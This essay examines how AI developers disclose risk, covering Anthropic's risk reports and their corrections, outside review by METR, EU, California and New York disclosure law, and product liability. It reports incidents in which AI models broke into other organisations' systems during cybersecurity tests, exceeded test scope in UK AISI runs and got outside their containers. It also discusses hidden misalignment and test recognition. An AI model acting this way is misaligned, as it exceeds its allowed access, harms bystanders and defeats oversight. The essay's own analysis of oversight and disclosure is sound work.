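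The February report had rated the risk without considering these platforms. In August, Anthropic changed its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Its search of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, so the correction did not depend on anyone having been harmed. Anthropic could make it because the original rating relied on a false factual assumption about where the safeguards were running.

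An outsider could not have found the gap by reading the February report. Replacing "very low" with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would not have helped, because that number would have been based on the same false assumption. If the report had listed every way people could access the models, with the safeguards on each, someone who worked with the contractors might have noticed that their platforms were missing.

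In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had been using models outside their assigned work, and the access remained open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data.

Other errors concerned the models' behaviour. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the models might have had internet access. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic ran this search only after similar events at OpenAI, and asks whether the company would notice if its models were misbehaving badly.

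The search was incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff found more transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. These revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore did not know about this incident when it rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 in February, and neither did METR when it reviewed the rating in March.

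On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that in nine of its 43 test runs, Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published its August report ten days later without having reviewed the transcripts of those runs. It published its analysis of them, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on October 23.

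Outsiders helped expose most of these failures, through a tip, a government test and a request for transcripts. Each time, they examined the systems or made the company look again. Scrutinising the words "very low" would not have exposed the failures.

If regulators or customers judged developers by counting the errors they disclose, a developer that searched its records thoroughly would also look worse than one that had never searched. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz criticises many of the August report's arguments but thought slightly better of the company for revealing so much.

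### What makes a disclosure checkable

Outsiders can most easily check claims that could turn out to be false. Anthropic said in July that it had found three incidents, and the fourth showed that its search had been incomplete. Its claim that its "threat modeling is sufficient" is much harder to test, because only harm through an unlisted pathway would clearly refute it, and by then it would be too late. A developer can usually replace such a claim with narrower ones, for example that a particular filter runs on every route to the model, or that staff have reviewed every incident reported before a certain date.

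A developer should also report how reliably its searches find incidents. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, and the search found the four known incidents again but no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A search with a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time, so the result rules out only detection rates below 47%, with 95% confidence. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any that remain. Outsiders would learn far more if the company hid 100 realistic examples among the transcripts and reported how many the search found.

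A developer can say in advance what observations would change its rating. Anthropic's Mythos Preview report has a section on this. The company's August report lists four ways the assessment could be wrong, including that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. These warnings are useful, but readers also need to know what the company would expect to see if one of them were true, and what it would then do.

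Suppose the developer in the safeguard example promises to buy the safeguard if it finds a serious unauthorised action in its next million sessions. A critic thinks such actions would occur once in 10 million sessions if the system were fairly safe and once in 500,000 if it were dangerous, and considers the two possibilities equally likely. The critic would then expect 0.1 incidents in a million sessions from a fairly safe system and 2 from a dangerous one. The chance of a clean record is therefore about 90% if the system is fairly safe and 14% if it is dangerous. A clean record would lower the critic's probability that the system is dangerous from 50% to 13%.

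If the developer's search finds half of all incidents, the same record lowers the critic's probability only to 28%. The developer does not need to estimate p, but the critic can judge how strong the evidence is only if the developer discloses how many sessions it searched and how well the search detects incidents.

Anthropic has set a fairly precise trigger for automated research. Its policy counts AI progress as dramatically accelerated if the rate has doubled and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year's improvement is equivalent to using nine times as much computing power, a year at the doubled rate would be equivalent to using 81 times as much. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. People can argue about the measurements behind that statement,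 which is much more productive than arguing about whether the acceleration is "dramatic".

A trigger is less useful if the developer can change it when a model is close to meeting it. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons once covered models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to the August report, the company's models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz accepts that developers may sometimes have good reasons to loosen a rule, but wants them to need much stronger reasons than they do now, especially when a model is about to meet the threshold. A developer that changes a threshold could report for at least one more cycle whether its models meet the old one, so that readers can distinguish a change in the models from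 a change in the rules.

A risk report's conclusion should account for every risk the report discusses. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers the danger that misalignment could spread through a deployed system during use. Anthropic discussed this danger in its Mythos Preview report, and Redwood broadly agreed with the analysis. But Anthropic's overall assessment did not mention the danger, so readers could not tell whether it had affected the rating. Outsiders can check for this kind of omission without special access, provided the developer shows how each part of the analysis contributes to the overall rating.

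Reviewers need access to the underlying evidence, because some of the most important errors were in the reports' factual assumptions. They also need to be free to publish what they find. Under the terms of the October review, Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing anything. In the November reviews, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on it. Readers who learn that a conclusion depends on redacted evidence cannot check that evidence themselves, but they can at least ask for a second reviewer to see it.

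## What disclosure rules let regulators do

METR can examine Anthropic's evidence only because Anthropic allows it. A law could make that access compulsory, and by December 2026 the European Union, California and New York had all passed laws requiring developers to describe the risks of their AI systems in writing. None of these laws requires developers to quantify the risk. The bigger difference between them is in what officials may do after reading a disclosure. If the EU rejects a company's judgement about risk, it will be able to take the system off the market, while the two states can mainly fine developers for failing to disclose, making false statements or breaking their own commitments.

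### Acceptable residual risk in the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks. It must first remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot remove, and then give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. The risk that remains, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*).

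A provider cannot honestly judge a risk acceptable if it does not know how large the risk is, so Article 9 seems to rule out deploying a system with a serious unquantified risk. But the Act sets no threshold for acceptable risk, and the provider makes the first judgement. The Commission's original proposal applied the acceptability test to "any" residual risk. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called that approach unworkable and supported amendments that would let providers consider reasonableness, costs and benefits. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets "acceptable residual risk" using the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

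ALARP and the words "technically feasible" can impose different requirements. The £40 million safeguard is technically feasible, so on a literal reading the provider must add it even if p is one in a billion. Under ALARP the provider could refuse, because at that probability the safeguard would avert only £5 of expected harm.

Paragraph 3 of Article 9 limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. But if nobody knows how to find or remove hidden misalignment, a provider could argue that Article 9 does not cover it. A regulator could reply that restricting what a system can access is a design measure that reduces the harm from any kind of misalignment.

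No authority can enforce Article 9 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A provider that puts a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type without complying until it significantly changes the design.

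Once Article 9 applies, authorities will be able to request information, carry out inspections, order a provider to withdraw a system, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office will have these powers over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and national authorities will supervise most of the others. Before overruling a provider's judgement, an authority will have to decide what "probability" means.

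### What counts as the probability of harm

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) says the Commission has never published a method for calculating it, and compares the problem to a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of similar days, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain.

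An AI provider could truthfully report either the chance that a single interaction causes harm or the chance that at least one interaction causes harm in a year. Suppose each interaction has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing harm, independently of the others, and people use the system 100 million times a year. The chance of at least one harmful interaction in the year is then 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^100,000,000, or about 63%.

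The answer also depends on how the provider treats uncertainty. A frequentist, who equates probability with observed frequency, may assign zero probability to an event that has never happened. A Bayesian starts from a prior belief and gets a figure above zero. A cautious assessor might use the upper end of a confidence interval, and a lenient one the lower end. Here are three of these methods applied to the developer that ran 300,000 test episodes without a failure and expects 100 million uses.

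| Method | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Bayesian estimate, starting with every rate equally likely | About 1 in 300,000 | About 333 |
| 95% upper bound | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation suits them. Under observed frequency, a company can even benefit from collecting little data, because ten clean tests give the same estimate of zero as 300,000. Using the upper bound gives companies a reason to test more, since the bound would be about 26% after only ten clean tests. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would show an authority how much the result depends on the method, though it would not help with a model that recognises tests.

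They also argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which regulators consider how bad a harm would be before considering how likely it is. Multiplying the two can make an extreme harm look minor. If p is 0.00001 in the safeguard example, the expected harm is only £100,000, but a severity-first regulator would still closely examine a system that could do £10 billion of damage. This is a sensible way to decide which systems to examine when nobody knows p, but the regulator would still need another rule to decide whether to allow the deployment.

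Some critics doubt that a better definition would be enough. One is Professor Moore, who represents trade unions on the European committee drafting standards for the Act. Moore argues in the Institute for the Future of Work's *Inside the Black Box* (2025) that nobody can quantify risk when hazards are unpredictable and arise in unknown future environments. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, adds that risk regulation works best on problems that are easy to quantify and can make policy decisions look technical. For example, when a provider's engineers call a risk "acceptable" in a technical file, they are deciding how much danger other people should bear.

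### The example of medical devices

Makers of medical devices have worked with similar wording for years. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation also requires residual risk to be acceptable, but it specifies that manufacturers must weigh that risk against the benefit to the patient. They must reduce risks as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and then tell users about the risks that remain.

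Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, the manufacturer first writes down its criteria for acceptable risk, including criteria for risks whose probability it cannot estimate. For those risks, it lists the possible consequences and bases its evaluation on them. If a residual risk fails the criteria and cannot practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer has to show that the device's benefits outweigh it. The manufacturer also judges whether the overall residual risk is acceptable and, if so, discloses the significant residual risks to users. When manufacturers classify how dangerous a software failure would be, IEC 62304, a related standard for device software, requires them to assume that the software will fail.

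If the developer in the safeguard example followed ISO 14971, it would have to decide, before seeing its test results, what to do if it could not estimate p. It also could not weigh its £100 million gain against the harm, because device law counts benefits to patients, not profits.

The comparison is limited because a device has a stated purpose, while a general-purpose model has no single purpose. A model could also harm people who have never used it, whereas the patient who bears a device's risk usually stands to benefit from it.

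### The EU code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. To show that they comply, they can follow the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing the code is voluntary. Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that providers may rely on an approved code but are not legally presumed to comply if they follow one.

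Under Commitment 4 of the safety chapter, signatories set criteria for accepting systemic risk, assess whether their model meets them, and use the result to decide whether to proceed. The criteria must include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty. Signatories may express their estimates of probability and severity in numbers or in words. They must send the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The report must explain why the risk is acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

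The code therefore calls for the judgement that is missing when a company merely says it accepts the residual risk. Its weakness is that each company writes its own criteria. Suppose the developer in the example will accept a chance of harm of at most 0.01, but can say only that p is between 0.00001 and 0.02. If it applies its limit to the top of that range, it must buy the safeguard, which lowers the top to 0.01, but if it applies the limit to the bottom, it can deploy without the safeguard. The AI Office can ask which end the developer used, and why, even if it has no estimate of its own.

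Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with turnover above about £1.3 billion, the maximum fine is more than the £40 million safeguard would cost.

### California and New York

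California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) described the law's main duties while it was still a bill. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and a transparency report that discloses their risk assessments.

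Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law closely follows California's, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

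The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state could have used that ban to challenge a decision to deploy. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no such ban.

Under the amended Act, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes its capability thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. When it deploys a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outsiders played. Every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive these summaries and may write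 further reporting rules.

The Act barely addresses risks that nobody could measure. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, so a developer could leave out a danger of unknown size by arguing that nobody has shown it to be material. The developer must summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework, but the Act does not specify what to do when an assessment reaches no answer. A developer could comply by writing that it had been unable to estimate the chance of hidden misalignment, or by calling that chance "low".

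The state could fine the second developer only if "low" was materially false or misleading. That would be hard to prove, since the word has no agreed meaning and the Act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption would even protect a company that wrongly said its filters were running everywhere, if it reasonably believed they were.

The state attorney general can also seek a penalty when a developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the safeguard example, a developer that promised the safeguard in its framework and then left it out would save £40 million and risk a first penalty of at most $1 million. Penalties for breaking a framework also give developers a reason to promise less in it.

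| Rule | Applies from | What the developer must state | What an authority may do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Residual risk is acceptable | Inspect, fine, order withdrawal | €15m or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (code voluntary) | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Under the code, whether risk meets the developer's own criteria | Evaluate the model, fine, order withdrawal | €15m or 3% of turnover |
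| SB 53 | January 2026 | Summary of its own assessments | Seek penalties for silence, falsehood or a broken framework | $1m per violation |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | Summary of its own assessments | The same, and add reporting rules | $1m, then $3m |

None of these laws has an equivalent of the rule that makes banks hold capital against risks their models leave out. In both states, developers face no direct penalty for admitting that a risk is unmeasured, so honest developers have less reason to hide it. But developers also gain nothing by measuring the risk.

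Two bills in the New York State Senate would go further. One, introduced in May 2026, would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. The other concerns outside verification that developers follow them. Both went to committee.

### What companies have disclosed so far

State penalties depend partly on what a developer promises in its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The assessors published their reasoning and any supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores. The totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could score much higher by adopting one another's practices.

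Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Officials will therefore find the fewest commitments to enforce in these frameworks where the risk is hardest to measure. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. New York will require developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks, which should make it harder to weaken commitments unnoticed.

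The assessors scored only whether companies had made written commitments, not how good those commitments were or what the companies did in practice. The criteria also follow a risk management framework that one of the assessors had helped to develop, so a company with a different approach could score badly while managing risk well. But an official who enforces a company's framework has to work from its text, so the low scores matter even if some companies do more than they promise.

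Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied a much wider group, made up of the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model searched the relevant passages for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks, and people checked every classification. Recognising that a risk existed or mattered counted as an acknowledgement, even if the company didn't say how it was addressing the risk.

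Saeri and colleagues found that 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk at all. For the largest 1,000, the estimate was 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company may manage a risk without discussing it. Their sample also leaves out several developers of the most capable models because those companies were not publicly listed. Most of these disclosures were voluntary, so the study shows how little companies volunteer rather than what they would disclose if a law required it.

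Saeri and colleagues take evidence about compulsory disclosure from climate policy. When Britain made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. This is encouraging, but emissions are measured in tonnes, so investors and campaigners can compare a company's total with another company's, or with its own from a year earlier. They could not compare two AI developers that both call their risk "low" in this way.

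### Representative Casar and the missing logs

On 10 August 2026 Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, sought more than a summary of the three break-ins by Anthropic's models that the company had disclosed in July. He sent Anthropic a list of questions and asked for the logs. The company replied on 24 August, but in a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs and, by his account, had not fully answered most of the questions.

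The unanswered questions included how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside the container meant to confine it, and whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. That month the company disclosed a fourth. Anthropic had also told Casar that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior". He replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs.

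Casar could identify exactly what was missing, but in his letters he could only ask for it. He set a deadline of 15 September and cited no penalty for missing it. Anthropic had some reason to be careful, since logs of successful break-ins could help attackers or expose the victims' weaknesses. That is a reason to show the logs to an official in confidence, or to publish them with redactions, rather than withhold them from everyone.

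The state laws might not have helped much. New York's Act will require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and California's requires it within 15 days. But most kinds of incident on New York's list involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it found no attempt at concealment in its cases, and nobody reported any injuries, so the cases would probably not have qualified. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to ask for more. As written, the Act requires developers to keep the redacted parts of published documents for five years, but it does not expressly let the office demand them.

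### Whether mandated disclosure works

The best-known critics of compulsory disclosure, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that it usually fails because too many people have to do their part well. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it well, and ordinary people must read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. People facing a mortgage or a medical consent form rarely do all of this, and each new form leaves them less attention for the others. Lawmakers keep adding disclosures because they cost the government little and provoke less opposition than telling companies what to do, so disclosure can take the place of rules that would work better.

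New York's experience supports that last point, since the legislature dropped its ban on unreasonably risky deployments but kept the reporting requirement. The argument about readers applies less well. Hardly any chatbot users will read a risk report, but METR, journalists and rival researchers do, and it takes only one competent reader to find a mistake. Such readers are useful only if they can see the evidence and somebody can act on what they find.

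In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) defend mandatory disclosure that varies with the audience. A regulator might see a system's full design, while the public sees its error rates. They treat companies and agencies that make decisions with algorithms as the public's agents, which may use secrecy to hide poor or self-serving choices. They therefore argue that courts and regulators should not take trade secrecy claims at face value. If a hiring program makes far more mistakes about one group than another, they would presume that its owner must disclose more unless the owner can justify the pattern.

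This has an advantage over New York's redaction rule, which lets the developer decide what to remove and then explain why. But their trigger depends on counting mistakes, and a catastrophe that has never happened has no error rate. A regulator of frontier AI could use near misses as the trigger instead. If a model got out of its container, for example, the law could presume that an inspector may see the logs unless the developer gives a good reason to withhold them.

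Penalties also make disclosure more useful, because a developer that could be fined for a false claim about its filters has a reason to check them before publishing. But this works only for claims that somebody can show to be false, so regulators would get more from these laws by requiring testable claims.

### Warnings that spur rivals

Disclosure can also lead competitors to speed up, because a developer that reports a dangerous capability reveals that it has built a model with that capability. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a danger and must decide whether to publish a warning. The warning helps others protect themselves, but a competitor that sees it infers that the laboratory is more likely to be far ahead.

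Let q be the probability that a laboratory with such proof is far ahead, and u the lowest probability at which the rival finds it worth speeding up. Let b be the laboratory's benefit from warning. If the rival speeds up, the laboratory loses K_H if it is far ahead and a smaller amount, K_L, if it is not. When q is above u, the rival speeds up after a warning with probability b/b†, up to a maximum of 1, where

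b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

Suppose q is 0.6, u is 0.5, K_H is 2 and K_L is 1. Then b† is 4, and if b is 2, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. If a government raises b to 3 by rewarding laboratories for warnings, they publish 50% more warnings, but the rival speeds up after 75% of them. Warnings therefore make the rival speed up 2.25 times as often. An observer who counted the warnings and checked their accuracy would notice the increase in warnings but not the rival's response.

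In the model, voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident if the laboratory publishes them only to prevent accidents. The laboratory would suffer from an accident too, so it warns only when the protection outweighs the danger from a hastier rival. A laboratory that is paid or legally required to publish may do so even when the warning adds more danger than protection. With the figures above, if every laboratory had to publish its proof, the rival would put the chance that the sender was far ahead at 0.6 and would always speed up. Compulsory warnings would then reduce the risk only if the protection they prompted outweighed the danger added by the faster race.

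The model is not based on data, and Ding accepts that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release schedule. Real reports may reveal more than the model assumes, since they often include test scores as well as a warning. Anthropic cited the same concern about revealing too much when it redacted METR's evidence about the speed of its research.

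In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can make each public warning much less likely to make the rival speed up. New York's quarterly summaries of internal risk could serve as such a channel. The Act exempts them from the state's freedom of information law, so rivals will not be able to read them, but neither will METR, journalists or members of Congress unless the state chooses to pass them on.

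## Whether disclosure shields the developer from liability

Besides action by regulators, a developer can face lawsuits from people the system injures, investors who lose money, and states that want a court to change how the company works. A good warning can defeat an investor's claim and partly answer a user's, but it is no defence against a claim by a bystander who never saw it. Any of these claimants can also quote the disclosure to show that the developer knew about the danger.

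### Warnings and design in American law

American product liability is mostly state law, but many courts follow the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a product can be defective in its manufacture, design, or instructions and warnings. Courts judge a warning by its content, clarity and prominence, and by who is likely to read it. Courts are still deciding whether AI software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot app. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned flaws in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

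In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn only of risks that were known or knowable from the best science of the time. Under that rule, a developer need not describe a failure that nobody could have foreseen. But it would probably have to warn of a danger it knows about and can't measure, such as the possibility that a model may behave worse outside tests.

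A warning works best when it tells users how to avoid the danger. The previous edition of the Restatement, from 1965, treated a product as free of defects if it was safe for anyone who followed its warning. "Do not give this agent administrator passwords" might meet that standard, but "This model may be misaligned in ways we have not found" could not, because it gives users no instruction to follow.

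When people can only accept or refuse a risk, a warning lets them choose. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man caught polio from a vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic. The chance of catching it from the vaccine was about one in a million, but his chance of catching it without the vaccine was about as small. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer should have made sure people like him received a warning. He could have compared the two risks because somebody had estimated both. A developer that knows only that the probability of harm is between 0.00001 and 0.02 can't give its customers as good a basis for choosing.

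Even an excellent warning does not usually excuse a dangerous design. Under the 1998 Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A manufacturer that could reasonably have adopted the safer design cannot rely on a warning that leaves "a significant residuum" of risk.

The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tyre exploded. The tyre had a prominent label warning against this mismatch. The court still upheld a finding of defective design, because the company could have used a safer bead (the wire hoop that grips the wheel), as its competitors did.

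The £40 million safeguard in the earlier example is an obvious alternative design, since the developer has priced it and knows that it halves p. Under Judge Learned Hand's classic 1947 test, a developer is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Counting only the harm that the safeguard would avert, the developer was negligent to omit it if p was above 0.008, the same threshold as in the expected-value calculation. A warning changes that comparison only if it makes the harm less likely.

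It then matters who has to prove what p was. In most states the injured person must show that the alternative design was worth adopting, and may fail if they can't estimate p. California's Supreme Court reversed the burden for one of its tests of defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under that test, once plaintiffs show that the design caused their injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, much as a British employer must prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable. A developer that has told the public that nobody can measure the risk will struggle to prove that the benefits are greater.

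### People who never received the warning

A driver in California lost control of a new car, apparently because of a faulty drive shaft, and hit another vehicle. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the state's Supreme Court let the people in the other vehicle sue the manufacturer. The court said bystanders deserved, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can inspect a product and choose a reputable maker.

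The same reasoning applies to opaque AI systems. A customer could in principle read a developer's risk report and buy a different model, but the owner of a computer that an AI agent breaks into has no such choice. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and no warning to OpenAI's customers could have counted as Hugging Face's consent.

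A business customer may agree by contract to bear certain losses, or to compensate the developer if outsiders sue. These terms decide which of the two companies pays, but they don't prevent outsiders from bringing claims.

Warnings can protect outsiders indirectly if the recipients act on them. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), another asbestos case, California's Supreme Court accepted that a supplier may sometimes meet its duty to warn by warning a knowledgeable business customer and reasonably relying on it to pass the warning on. A developer could warn a hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on its model, and the hospital could tell its doctors. But no customer could pass a warning to everyone a £10 billion failure might harm.

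### A company's own words as evidence

American courts generally let claimants use a company's statements against it, and a risk report contains many. These statements matter most when the claimant seeks punitive damages, which courts may impose on a defendant that consciously disregarded a danger.

The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), about a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Jurors heard that Ford's crash tests had revealed the danger and that fixes would have cost a few dollars a car. They awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that amount.

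The economist Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish companies for analysing risk. In his study, *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about a car maker that had declined to add a safety feature. They treated a company that had weighed costs against lives no better than one that had not, and often worse. When the company had used a higher value of life, which should lead it to build safer cars, the mock jurors tended to award higher damages, apparently because they took the figure as a starting point.

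Under *Edwards*, British law requires a company to weigh risk against cost before an accident. But if an American developer does this and records that it rejected a £40 million safeguard because it would avert only £5 million of harm, a plaintiff's lawyer can read that record to a jury.

Plaintiffs can demand internal documents once a lawsuit is under way, so keeping the risk analysis private would not protect the developer. Publishing it mainly makes the evidence available earlier and to more people. To leave no evidence at all, a developer would have to skip the analysis, which is much worse for safety than doing it in secret.

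### The European Union's new directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules for products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to some private property and data. Families could therefore use the directive if the £10 billion harm consists of deaths, but companies could not use it to recover lost business income. A developer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

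A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, so a warning can affect what people are entitled to expect. But under the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that guide interpretation, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, because the test concerns the expectations of the public at large. The result is similar under American law.

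Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If their case is plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence. If the developer doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies when the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. From December 2027, the AI Act's duty to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level could count as such a requirement for the high-risk systems it covers.

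Another presumption helps claimants who face excessive difficulty proving their case, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. They need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The developer may rebut the presumption, but if it has written that the tools for understanding its model may not exist, it can hardly argue that an injured patient should have been able to explain what went wrong.

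### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer escapes liability under the directive if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant knowledge is the most advanced that was accessible, whether or not the manufacturer had it. A developer must also keep up with new research for as long as the product remains under its control, which may be years for a model on its own servers. The directive lets member states withhold this defence in some circumstances.

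The old directive had a similar defence, but courts refused to apply it to known risks that producers could not detect in individual products. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients in England had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood authorities knew that some donated blood was infected, but for much of the period they had no test to identify which bags were infected. The High Court held that the defence covers only unknown risks, so a producer that knows of a risk cannot rely on it, even if the producer was unable to find the defect in a particular item. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion in 1995 about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack.

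Hidden misalignment resembles the infected blood in that researchers have described the problem, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a given model has it. If courts follow the blood case, which does not bind them, the defence will fail. A developer could answer that an infected bag differs from the other bags, whereas every copy of a model is the same, so the question is whether anyone could have discovered a flaw in the design. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments for a frontier model.

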